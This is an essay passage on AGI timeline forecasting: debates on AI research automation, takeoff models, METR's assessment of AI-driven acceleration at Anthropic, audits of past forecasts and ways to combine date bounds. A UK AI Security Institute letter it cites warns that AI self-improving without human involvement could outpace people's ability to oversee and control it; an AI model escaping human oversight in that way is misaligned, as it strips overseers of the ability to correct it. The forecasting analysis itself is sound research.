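In January 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, argued about these quantities with another reader in the comments on Newman's essay. Greenblatt thought there was about a 20% chance that by January 2027 AI would make the researchers at a company such as OpenAI as productive as if they worked ten times faster. The AI would do most of a research engineer's job, and he thought it quite likely that developers could build it by scaling up existing methods.

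Thane Ruthenis, another writer on AI alignment, replied that experiments are delayed by a shortage of chips rather than of engineers. A team that picks the wrong idea for a large training run can waste millions of dollars of computing power. Picking the right one takes research taste, the ability to judge which ideas are worth trying and will still work at full scale. An idea that does well in a small test also has to fit the rest of the system. For example, it might need data in a form that the company's fastest code never produces, and only senior staff know the system well enough to notice. Ruthenis added that AI companies had plenty of money, so they would already have hired more competent engineers if a shortage of them had been the constraint.

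Greenblatt pointed out that he had predicted ten times the labor (L in the formula), not ten times the progress (R). He thought it plausible, though somewhat unlikely, that a shortage of chips would keep algorithmic progress close to its old pace. He also thought that engineering made up most of the labor, and that good engineers save computing power by making experiments more efficient. As for hiring, nobody can recruit engineers who work around the clock at ten times human speed for almost nothing. He calculated that 50 copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each busy a quarter of the time, would cost about $400,000 a year at public prices, which is comparable to one employee's salary.

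Ruthenis accepted the distinction but expected even the labor to speed up only about twofold. He thought faster engineers would still have to wait for good ideas, and that an AI able to improve those ideas or reliably pick the best ones would already be AGI. He had seen roughly no improvement in this ability from GPT-3 to o1. Another commenter replied that an AI improving steadily from far below human level would look useless at innovation until it had nearly reached that level.

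Greenblatt and Ruthenis agreed that their dispute was over whether scaled-up versions of existing methods could automate the engineering, and whether that would greatly increase the effective labor. Greenblatt was largely right about the engineering. By May 2026, according to company figures that Salvaggio quotes, Claude had written 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its software.

The effect on labor is harder to measure. In a note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa tried to infer it from another Anthropic figure, which showed that its staff merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and coding replaces other work moderately well, eight times as much code means √8, or about 2.8, times as much research. Kwa concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. If coding and other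 work had to go together in fixed proportions, staff could not usefully have produced more than twice as much code, however fast they wrote it.

That argument holds only if a line of code is worth as much as before. One reader objected that his team now tests more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as it used to. Others at METR also disagreed with Kwa's assumptions. If the extra code is mostly for ideas that nobody would have bothered to test before, Anthropic's eightfold increase is compatible with Ruthenis's twofold one.

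### The loop in Davidson's model

Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), a report for Open Philanthropy, adds research feedback to Cotra's approach by letting AI affect algorithms, chip prices and spending, which Cotra had projected separately. Davidson asked how long it would take to get from AI that could do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them.

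The model repeats the same steps year after year:

1. Spending, chip prices and algorithms determine the effective compute of the largest training run.
2. Effective compute determines what share of cognitive tasks AI can do.
3. AI takes over those tasks throughout the economy, including in research on chips and algorithms. A CES function combines them with the tasks that people still do, so the remaining human tasks hold back the total.
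4. The extra research improves chips and algorithms, and impressive AI attracts more investment. Effective compute therefore grows faster in the next round.

Much depends on how much more effective compute AI needs to do all the tasks than to do 20% of them. If it needs 1,000 times as much and effective compute grows tenfold a year, the increase takes three years without any feedback. If help from AI makes each tenfold increase take 30% less time than the one before, the total falls to 2.2 years.

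Davidson's model covers the whole economy, so it can show effects that a model of one company can't, such as AI helping to build chip factories. It also requires an estimate of the computing power needed to automate everything, so it shares the largest uncertainty in Cotra's work.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project released its own model in December 2025. It simulates a leading AI company rather than the whole economy, and it separates the abilities that Greenblatt and Ruthenis argued about. Human programmers and AI agents supply coding labor. A CES function combines this labor with computing power to calculate how many experiments the company can run, and research taste determines how much the company gains from each. The results make algorithms more efficient, which raises effective compute and improves the AI's coding and taste, but new ideas get harder to find as algorithms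 improve.

The first important milestone is the Automated Coder. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines it as the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Once coding is no longer a constraint, the pace depends more on research taste and chips. A forecaster who agrees with Ruthenis can therefore enter low values for both and get a slow takeoff from the same model.

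Mid-2026 revisions lowered the estimated probability of the fastest takeoffs. The forecasting model had assumed that a company benefits from a better algorithm immediately, but the company has to train a new AI system first. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, also allowed for unknown steps that have to happen in sequence. He gave a 25% chance that such steps would keep the time from an Automated Coder to AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks above six months. But the forecasting model also leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips. Halstead thought that including it would make a takeoff of more than five years quite unlikely.

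#### From time horizons to coding speed-up

At first the model relied on METR's time horizons, and the horizon an Automated Coder would need was largely a guess. After seeing Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the required 80%-reliability horizon from three years to one. He thought horizons were doubling every four months, so this change alone moved his forecast for the milestone about six months earlier.

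In mid-2026 the forecasters gave most weight to a different measure, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. A speed-up of 1 means no help, so they subtracted 1 and assumed that the rest grows exponentially:

months = D × log2((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Here u is the speed-up today, U is the speed-up that an Automated Coder would provide, and D is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo estimated u = 2, U = 20 and D = 5, which gives 5 × log2(19), or about 21 months. The full model adds feedback, so the doubling time gets shorter as the milestone approaches.

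| Assumption changed | Months to an Automated Coder |
| --- | --- |
| None | 21 |
| The required speed-up is 32 | 25 |
| The doubling time is 3.5 months | 15 |
| Today's speed-up is 4 | 13 |
| Today's speed-up is 1.04 | 44 |

The required speed-up matters much less than the required time horizon did, which is why the forecasters preferred this method. But the result depends heavily on today's speed-up, which nobody knows well. Anthropic's employees reported an average speed-up of 4 in April 2026. Kokotajlo took 1.04 as something like a minimum, from a METR experiment that METR (2026) itself called very weak evidence. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who took part, and it couldn't reliably time developers who ran several agents at once. The 31-month gap between the last two rows comes entirely from this disagreement about today's speed-up.

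A third method extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue. All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. But he had chosen the parameters for all of them, and the forecasters acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views, so the agreement is weak evidence that the date is right.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

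In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provided evidence about the loop as a whole from inside an AI company. It was based on eleven weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff and included about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, though it had free use of Anthropic's models.

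METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The estimate comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

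The result is less certain than the confidence interval suggests. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR thought that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or that Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The result also relies on models that Anthropic hasn't released. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and no lasting change in the trend.

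METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI's help accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but thought other causes had probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. AI's contribution is less certain than the acceleration itself, because no one can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI's help.

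Part of the support is self-reported by staff. Users of the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. These polls were informal and may count extra tasks of little value. For this reason, METR (2026) distinguishes gains in speed from gains in value in its own survey of AI users.

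Still, the result surprised people on both sides. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt, who had defended the possibility of a tenfold gain in labor, expected AI research to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's staff hadn't expected a substantial acceleration either. METR's companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), says it is plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed its early warning threshold for automated research, but agrees that catastrophic risks from those models were low.

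#### What Anthropic removed

METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Outsiders would need this evidence to estimate how well labor replaces chips or how quickly ideas are getting harder to find. They can partly check the benchmark trend, but they have to trust METR on whether the loop will continue.

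Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, but he accepted that removing them made METR's work harder to check. Salvaggio is more suspicious: he describes METR as having close ties to the industry it monitors, and notes that the report appeared shortly before Anthropic planned to sell shares at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. A company about to go public benefits from a reputation for fast progress. But METR says it reached its conclusions independently, and it published the lower estimates along with the higher ones.

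### The AI Security Institute's letter

De Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) gave the British government a similar assessment. The letter, from the directors of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, was dated 29 November, and Downing Street published it the next day. The directors wrote that self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control it.

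Inc. Russia reports some of the figures behind the letter. In August 2026, Claude did most of the work, under human supervision, on 26% of Anthropic's research tasks, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, the average researcher's AI agents did the equivalent of almost six eight-hour days of work every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. At OpenAI's public prices, these agents would have cost about twice as much as the researchers' pay, excluding stock, in September.

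Much of this data consists of the companies' own estimates. According to Inc. Russia, the Institute said it didn't know when or by how much AI development would accelerate. It also said that shortages of computing power and new training data could slow progress, as could AI's inability to interpret ambiguous results by itself.

### What the evidence does to each bottleneck

#### Engineering labor

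OpenAI's figures are strong evidence against Ruthenis's argument that AI companies already had all the engineers they could use. A company short of chips wouldn't devote so many of them to agents if extra engineering were nearly worthless. Public prices overstate what the agents cost OpenAI, and some of the agents' work may be wasted, but the amount of work grew twelvefold in under a year, which suggests that researchers find it useful.

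#### Computing power for experiments

METR saw no evidence that limits on experiments, training compute, data or algorithms would significantly hold back Anthropic in the next 12 months. It wasn't confident in this, because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more.

The doubled pace is also evidence against the view that labor is a very poor substitute for chips. Suppose growth in training compute accounted for half of Anthropic's earlier progress. Since that growth didn't speed up, everything else had to improve three times as fast for the total to double. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, AI alone made everything else improve 2.6 times as fast. With equal weights and ρ = −1, even unlimited labor could not speed it up more than twofold. At the low end of METR's range, where total progress is only 1.3 times as fast, AI's contribution is a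 factor of about 1.5, which is below the ceiling of 2. So METR's central estimate supports the fast scenario, but its full range doesn't rule out a ceiling.

Whitfill and colleagues' compute slowdown model is harder to defend because it leaves out labor altogether. It could still hold if Anthropic had greatly increased the computing power it uses for experiments, since METR's public conclusion rules out only faster growth in training compute. Otherwise, the model's dates are too late for a company that can make this much use of AI labor.

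#### Research taste

Ruthenis's argument about taste has held up better. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training a model, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* describes AI proposing and testing ideas in some projects while people set priorities and decide which results to pursue. There are early signs of change. In preliminary results from P-Zero Research, which the AI Futures Project cites, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at judging research ideas, but only on tasks with verifiable answers.

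AI seems to have doubled Anthropic's pace without being very good at choosing research ideas. Ruthenis put the limit for AI short of AGI at roughly a doubling, and his view predicts that the gains will level off near that point until AI gets better at choosing ideas. If the pace keeps rising while people still choose the ideas, his limit was too low.

#### Data and messy work

METR's finding covers tasks that a computer or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that it may not extend to messy ones, so it is weak evidence about Newman's main bottleneck, the slow growth of judgment on problems without clear answers. Faster research could lead to new training methods that remove this bottleneck, but it can't remove the wait for feedback from the real world. The case for the fast scenario is therefore strongest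 for software and AI research.

Newman's assumption that AI would only double researchers' speed by 2035 now looks very hard to defend as a central guess. If METR is right, the pace of Anthropic's overall progress had already doubled by October 2026, and his slow scenario would require the acceleration to stop almost immediately and not resume for nine years. But METR looked only a year ahead for bottlenecks, so its assessment gives planners much more reason to bring forward their earliest date than their latest one.

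## Checking bounds against events

Nobody can show that a latest plausible date of 2060 is wrong until 2060, but a forecaster can check the inputs behind it much sooner. The forecaster lists the inputs, compares each with what happened, and recalculates the date with one correction at a time to see which mistakes matter. A tenfold mistake about the computation required moves Cotra's dates by less than three years as long as her trends continue, but the error from a mistaken growth rate grows every year.

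### Cotra's growth rates

Cotra's median of about 2050 now looks very late. Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* examines why, using a report card that John Crox published in 2025 on Davidson's model, which shares many of Cotra's inputs. Crox compared the forecasts with Epoch AI's data. Cotra and Davidson had been close on spending and the price of computation. But they had left out the length of training runs, which also increased, and they were badly wrong about algorithms, which became about three times as efficient every year instead of the 1.3 times they had forecast.

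According to Alexander, they expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it actually grew 10.7-fold. He describes the distance to AGI as about twelve orders of magnitude, a factor of 10^12. With Cotra's dating formula, that takes

12 / log10(3.6) = 21.6 years, or 12 / log10(10.7) = 11.7 years

Correcting one input at a time shows where the ten years went:

| Correction | Yearly growth | Years to cover twelve orders of magnitude |
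| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.6 | 22 |
| Physical computing power only | 4.7 | 18 |
| Algorithms only | 8.3 | 13 |
| Both | 10.7 | 12 |

The 3.6 may be too high, and it could be a slip, since it is also Alexander's figure for the actual growth of physical computing power. Cotra's best guesses for the years after 2025 multiply to 2.35, and Davidson's original settings gave about 2.5. At those rates the same distance takes 30 to 32 years, which makes the original error larger but doesn't change the corrected result.

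Cotra admitted that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main input. Her main source measured how much computation it took to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. That amount had halved every 16 months, which means algorithms had become about 1.7 times as efficient each year. She then assumed slower progress for a transformative model, because researchers can't directly optimize something nobody has built. Without that adjustment, the 22 years in the table would have been 18. The rest of the error came from the choice of task. Matching AlexNet had become easy, and later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones.

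If forecasters assume progress will be slower than it turns out to be, that error won't invalidate their latest date, but AGI could arrive before their earliest date. Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance that AGI would arrive by the year that is now a typical median forecast, partly because she used single values for the rates of progress in algorithms and chips. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, pointed out that using ranges would have made the forecast less certain.

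The faster growth also casts doubt on Cotra's limits for algorithmic progress. At threefold a year from 2020, the gains would have reached her limit for the lifetime anchor (a factor of 100) in 2024 and for the genome anchor (a factor of 1,000) in 2026. The limits could still be right, because they apply to a transformative model and the data come from existing ones. But anyone who still uses them needs a reason to expect algorithms to stop improving almost immediately.

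#### Whether a single input explains the miss

Crox's recalculation of Davidson's model gave about 2030 instead of 2040, after he changed both the growth rates and the amount of computation required. He guessed that AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, so he cut the requirement for full automation from 10^36 FLOP to 2 × 10^32. The new growth rates alone moved the date to late 2034, and the lower requirement alone moved it further, to 2032. Alexander overlooks the second change when he concludes that correcting the growth rates is enough to bring the forecast into line with current opinion.

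This supports the critics who think the problem was more fundamental. Yudkowsky had objected in 2021 that nobody knew the requirement, and Crox's second correction changes that number by a factor of 5,000. One critic of the retrospective argued that multiplying rough guesses works only when every guess is roughly right. If five guesses are each wrong by a factor of two, the errors usually combine to less than a factor of five, but a single guess with no basis in reality makes the answer useless. The critic also thought that much recent progress came from letting models reason for longer before they answer, which Cotra's formula leaves out. GPT-5 probably took less than ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, whereas earlier generations had each taken about 100 times as much as the one before.

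Alexander had already answered some of this. He thought reasoning models had changed the trend too little to matter on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude, and he found that Cotra's strangest anchors roughly canceled out. Keeping only the most plausible anchor, a human brain with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes her estimate. That stability doesn't show that the remaining anchor is right. An auditor who already knows the current consensus can also usually find a correction that reproduces it. The measured growth rates are good evidence that Cotra's dates were too late, but much weaker evidence that the corrected model gives the right date.

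### Newman's indicators

Newman's *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* is easier to audit because he wrote down what to look for. If AGI were only a few years away, he expected major progress on many of his indicators in 2025 and on more or less all of them in 2026. The main ones have come out as follows:

| Indicator | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Better reasoning in mathematics and code | Yes | Yes |
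| Better reasoning where answers are hard to check | Little sign | Partly |
| Agents in real use | In programming | Yes, mainly in programming |
| Long tasks in real work | Little sign | Disputed |
| Rapidly growing capital spending | Yes | Yes |
| A breakthrough as important as reasoning models | No clear case | No clear case |

To track progress in reasoning, Newman suggested watching FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. The best score was 41% at the end of 2025, almost exactly what forecasters had expected, and reached 94% by September 2026. In 2025, scores also rose from 24.5% to 72.6% on a benchmark of simple computer tasks, and the best AI beat the median forecast on the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench by 20 percentage points, Epoch AI found. But a computer can check the answers on all of these benchmarks. Newman also wanted the same training to work on tasks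 without clear answers, and the result there is poor, since Claude Fable 5 fully completed only 3% of month-long office projects.

In mid-2025, agents that book trips or order food struggled to find users, but coding agents did much better. Anthropic's Claude Code was bringing in more than $500 million a year by September 2025, and more than $2.5 billion by early February 2026, according to the AI Futures Project. In Newman's fast scenario, agents had mixed results in 2025 and were widely used in 2026. That is what happened among programmers, but use elsewhere is harder to judge.

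Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes AI completing very large software projects with only moderately sophisticated supporting software. The finding covers only work that is easy and cheap to check, and it excludes projects that need many new ideas. Newman's indicator, however, is about what people use AI for. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, examines such use with data from inside OpenAI and Google. It finds that real work was messier than benchmarks suggest, and that the tasks AI could complete were much shorter. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's AI could complete with 80% success in real work also grew far more slowly than METR's trend implies. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, which hadn't published comparable details, so his findings don't contradict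 METR's assessment of that company. But they make it risky to assume that an employer can hand AI projects as long as its benchmark horizon.

Capital spending shows no sign yet of the pullback that Newman thought possible. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, judged that computing power grew mostly on pace with their scenario in 2025. Chip sales have also kept growing fast while rental prices have risen, so spending has almost certainly grown at a high percentage rate too.

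Breakthroughs are the hardest indicator to score, because nobody has a test for what counts as one. In February 2026, Alexander saw only two changes of trend in the history of AI, one around 2010 and one around 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that AI had made some progress on learning from experience, but he didn't know how much. If 2025 and 2026 brought no breakthrough of the required size, then by Newman's count the earliest date should be later. But AI has sped up research at Anthropic anyway, so at least some of what Newman expected breakthroughs to deliver may not need them.

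#### What remains of the slow scenario

Events have ruled out the prediction that agents would still perform poorly after 2030. They have also shown that AI faces no general barrier at problems that take people a few hours, at least when a computer can check the answers. METR's assessment makes the assumption that AI would only double researchers' speed by 2035 barely defensible.

Other parts have held up. Newman expected simple scaling to slow down, and Lifland and Kokotajlo guessed in early 2026 that no leading company had done a training run substantially larger than that of GPT-4.5, which came out in February 2025. They were extremely uncertain because companies keep the details secret. If they were right, the bottleneck was real, but AI still improved by other means.

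Events haven't ruled out slow adoption either. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, the commentator Richard Hanania argues that people who predicted rapid improvement in AI were clearly right, which makes it more puzzling that economic growth and job losses haven't followed. The absence of large economic effects fits the slow scenario, but it is only weak evidence against the fast one, in which agents became widely useful only in 2026. Nothing so far refutes a latest date after 2035 for AGI as Newman defines it.

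### The AI Futures Project's revisions

The AI Futures Project has published its forecasts often enough for outsiders to follow each change. The dates below are its median forecasts, first for an Automated Coder and then for a superhuman AI researcher, a more demanding milestone.

| Forecast made in | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
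| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

#### Later in December 2025

The group's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) gave dates for full coding automation three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027*. With Lifland's median settings, the date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031, and the group itemized the five years:

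| Reason | Approximate delay |
| --- | --- |
| Less help from AI before it can fully automate coding | 2 years |
| New parameter estimates, mostly for time horizons | 1 year |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Counting the computing power that experiments need | 1 year |

The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* reported that Kokotajlo explained the revision on social media by saying things seemed to be going "somewhat slower" than the scenario. He was right, but with Lifland's settings, slower progress in time horizons accounted for only about 0.6 of the five years. Most of the delay came from correcting the model rather than from new evidence about AI. For example, the old version had allowed too little for ideas getting harder to find, and it contained the bug that exaggerated AI's help with research.

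#### The scenario's pace

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario with events by dividing the actual progress on each measure by the predicted progress. The combined figure was about 65%, and in July they raised it to about 75%.

The result depends on how one combines the measures. Averaging by category gave 58–66%, while treating every prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, the scenario predicted 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue rate reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Progress in time horizons was either on pace or a third too slow, because the group's published graph didn't match its model.

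Dividing the scenario's remaining time by the pace of progress relative to the scenario gives a new date. *AI 2027* described AI going from full coding automation to superintelligence during 2027, starting about 20 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, the 20 months become 31, and the process runs from late 2027 to mid-2029. The forecasters also allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, and estimated that the process would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

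#### Earlier in April and much earlier in November

By April 2026 the AI Futures Project had several reasons to move its dates earlier. METR had improved its measurements, and new models had kept to the fast trend of recent years. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of how long time horizons take to double from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the horizon an Automated Coder would need. Most of the change this time came from new evidence, though the estimate of the required horizon was still a judgment.

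In August the forecasters added their measures of coding speed-up and revenue, changed their dates only slightly, and said they were somewhat more confident. METR's assessment of Anthropic came less than three months later. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up overall progress at the company by a factor of 1.7. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. Events were five months ahead of *AI 2027* on this measure, although they had been behind it on most others.

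The forecasters moved their forecast for the superhuman AI researcher to 2027 and put the chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35–65%. Extending recent trends gave dates for the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. The median date was February 2027 when they kept only the simulations in their model that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, and later when the simulations also had to match a lower estimate for May 2026.

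The biggest single correction in December 2025 lowered the model's estimate of how much AI would help with coding before it could fully automate it. That help turned out to be much larger than expected in November, so the old model was more accurate on this point, partly because of a bug. The correction was still right, since a model that contains a mistake gives no reason to trust its answer, even if the answer proves accurate. But fixing known errors doesn't necessarily make a forecast more accurate if the remaining errors all bias it in the opposite direction.

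Mowshowitz thought many of these revisions came months late, because OpenAI and Anthropic had already been describing the acceleration publicly. He considers a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 slightly less than 50% likely. Cotra, who now works at METR, has also moved a long way from 2050. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), she thinks some of the evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". She also agreed that the debate urgently needs far more and better evidence. Most of the methods behind the November dates use data from Anthropic, which redacted much of what METR found, so the dates are less secure than the number of methods suggests.

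### Who was too slow

The same error was common outside the AI Futures Project. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with events. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, though reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate.

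| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (hard programming problems) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
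| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The largest error was in mathematics. A December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers had a median forecast of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%.

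He gives two reasons for his mistakes. AI had been improving faster since 2024, but he set many forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new trend continued. He also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. At the low end of a scale, moving from 2% to 4% is as much progress as moving from 10% to 20%, so someone who has seen a two-point gain and expects another will soon forecast too low.

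Most of the measures on Todd's list rose with the same underlying models, so they aren't independent tests, and the list is less conclusive than its length suggests. Forecasters also overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, and most of them correctly predicted that AI would not yet have a large effect on GDP or employment. Todd's scoring is a strong reason to distrust earliest dates for capabilities that a computer can test, but little reason to bring forward the date of a transformed economy.

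### When a bound has failed

A bound has clearly failed if the event happens before the earliest date or after the latest one, but by then a planner can do little about it. Three earlier signs of failure appear in these audits.

1. *A quantity passes a limit in the calculation.* If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, they will pass more of Cotra's ceilings long before anyone learns whether her late dates were right.
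2. *The forecaster's model gave what happened a very low probability.* Suppose she was 90% sure of her model, which gave an observation a 4% chance, and the alternative gave it 40%. After seeing it, her confidence in the model should fall to (0.9 × 0.04) / (0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.4), or about 47%.
3. *The errors fall on the same side.* One forecast that is too slow may be bad luck, but a run of them on measures that don't depend on one another usually means that a shared assumption is wrong.

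If progress is faster than expected, the earliest date may be too late, while the latest date still holds but may be later than necessary. If progress stalls, the latest date may be too early and the earliest date still holds. Because a surprise affects the two bounds differently, a forecaster who always moves both by the same amount is treating them as one estimate.

Once an earliest date has failed, a forecaster should stop using it as a bound, even if the year hasn't arrived yet. She can then correct the inputs one at a time and publish how much each correction moves the date, keeping new evidence separate from repairs to the method, as the AI Futures Project did in December 2025. The corrected model should also match measurements that weren't used to correct it. If it doesn't, or if several corrections would explain the failure equally well, she has to widen the range of dates. Lifland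 and colleagues were in that position in November, when they listed several possible reasons why their model had been wrong and couldn't settle on one.

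## Combining the bounds into a range of probabilities and reporting it

An earliest and a latest plausible date do not show how likely arrival is in the years between them. A forecaster can estimate this by treating the two dates as percentiles of one probability distribution. If arrival has a 10% chance by the earliest date and a 90% chance by the latest, the dates are the 10th and 90th percentiles, and the years between them form an 80% interval. Both dates must refer to the same event under the same conditions.

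The distribution should have a long tail of late dates, because arrival can't happen before today but can slip by decades. A convenient choice is the lognormal distribution, in which a wait of less than half the median is exactly as likely as a wait of more than twice the median. Its median is

median wait = √(t10 × t90)

where t10 and t90 are the years until the earliest and the latest date. Suppose a forecaster at the end of 2026 gives a 10% chance by the end of 2027, one year away, and 90% by the end of 2051, 25 years away. The median wait is √(1 × 25) = 5 years, which means the end of 2031. Someone who took the middle of the interval would say 2039, but on this curve the chance of a later arrival than that is only 22%. The most likely moment is about a year away, while the average wait is 11 years, because a few very late dates pull it up.

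Two percentiles don't determine the whole curve, so the forecaster should also estimate the median directly and compare it with the one the curve implies. If she thinks there is a 15% chance that transformative AI never arrives, there is no date by which she can give it a 90% chance of arriving, and she should say so.

### Widening the range for errors in the model

Models usually produce date ranges that are too narrow. Hobbhahn raised this objection to Cotra's fixed growth rates in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*.

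To see how much a fixed input matters, suppose transformative AI needs twelve more orders of magnitude of effective compute, with an 80% interval from 9 to 16. If effective compute grows fivefold a year, the median wait is 12 / log10(5), or 17 years, and the 80% interval runs from 13 to 23 years. Now let the growth rate be uncertain too, with an 80% interval from threefold to tenfold. The first uncertainty stretches or shrinks the wait by a factor of about 1.33 and the second by about 1.45. If they are unrelated, their logarithms combine like the sides of a right triangle:

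ln(spread) = √(ln(1.33)² + ln(1.45)²) = 0.47, so spread = 1.6

The interval becomes 17 / 1.6 to 17 × 1.6, or about 11 to 27 years. Even this might have been too narrow for Cotra's case, since growth turned out to be 10.7-fold by Alexander's figures.

Hobbhahn changed several of Cotra's inputs and then spread out his personal forecast a little further to allow for what the model left out. These are the dates by which he thought a developer could afford the computation:

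| | 10% | 50% | 75% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cotra's best guess | 2032 | 2052 | 2085 |
| Hobbhahn's version of her model | 2025 | 2036 | 2052 |
| Hobbhahn's personal forecast | 2028 | 2041 | 2058 |

In December 2023 he added that his median for AGI was 2030 or earlier, close to his previous 10% date. He had understood the problem but still didn't widen his range enough.

Putting ranges on a model's inputs doesn't account for factors the model leaves out. Karnofsky wrote on his blog, Cold Takes, that it was easy to picture transformative AI taking much more or much less time than Cotra's calculation implied. A breakthrough inspired by neuroscience might make enormous amounts of trial and error unnecessary, or some tasks might be impossible to learn by trial and error.

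One remedy is to give the model less than full weight. Suppose it gives a 10% chance by 2030 and 90% by 2045, and the forecaster would say 30% and 60% if she learned that the model was worthless. With 75% of the weight on the model, she gets

by 2030: 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 30% = 15%

by 2045: 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 60% = 82.5%

Her 10% date is now earlier than 2030 and her 90% date is later than 2045. The AI Futures Project similarly uses judgment to adjust its model's output, and publishes the results as "all-things-considered" forecasts.

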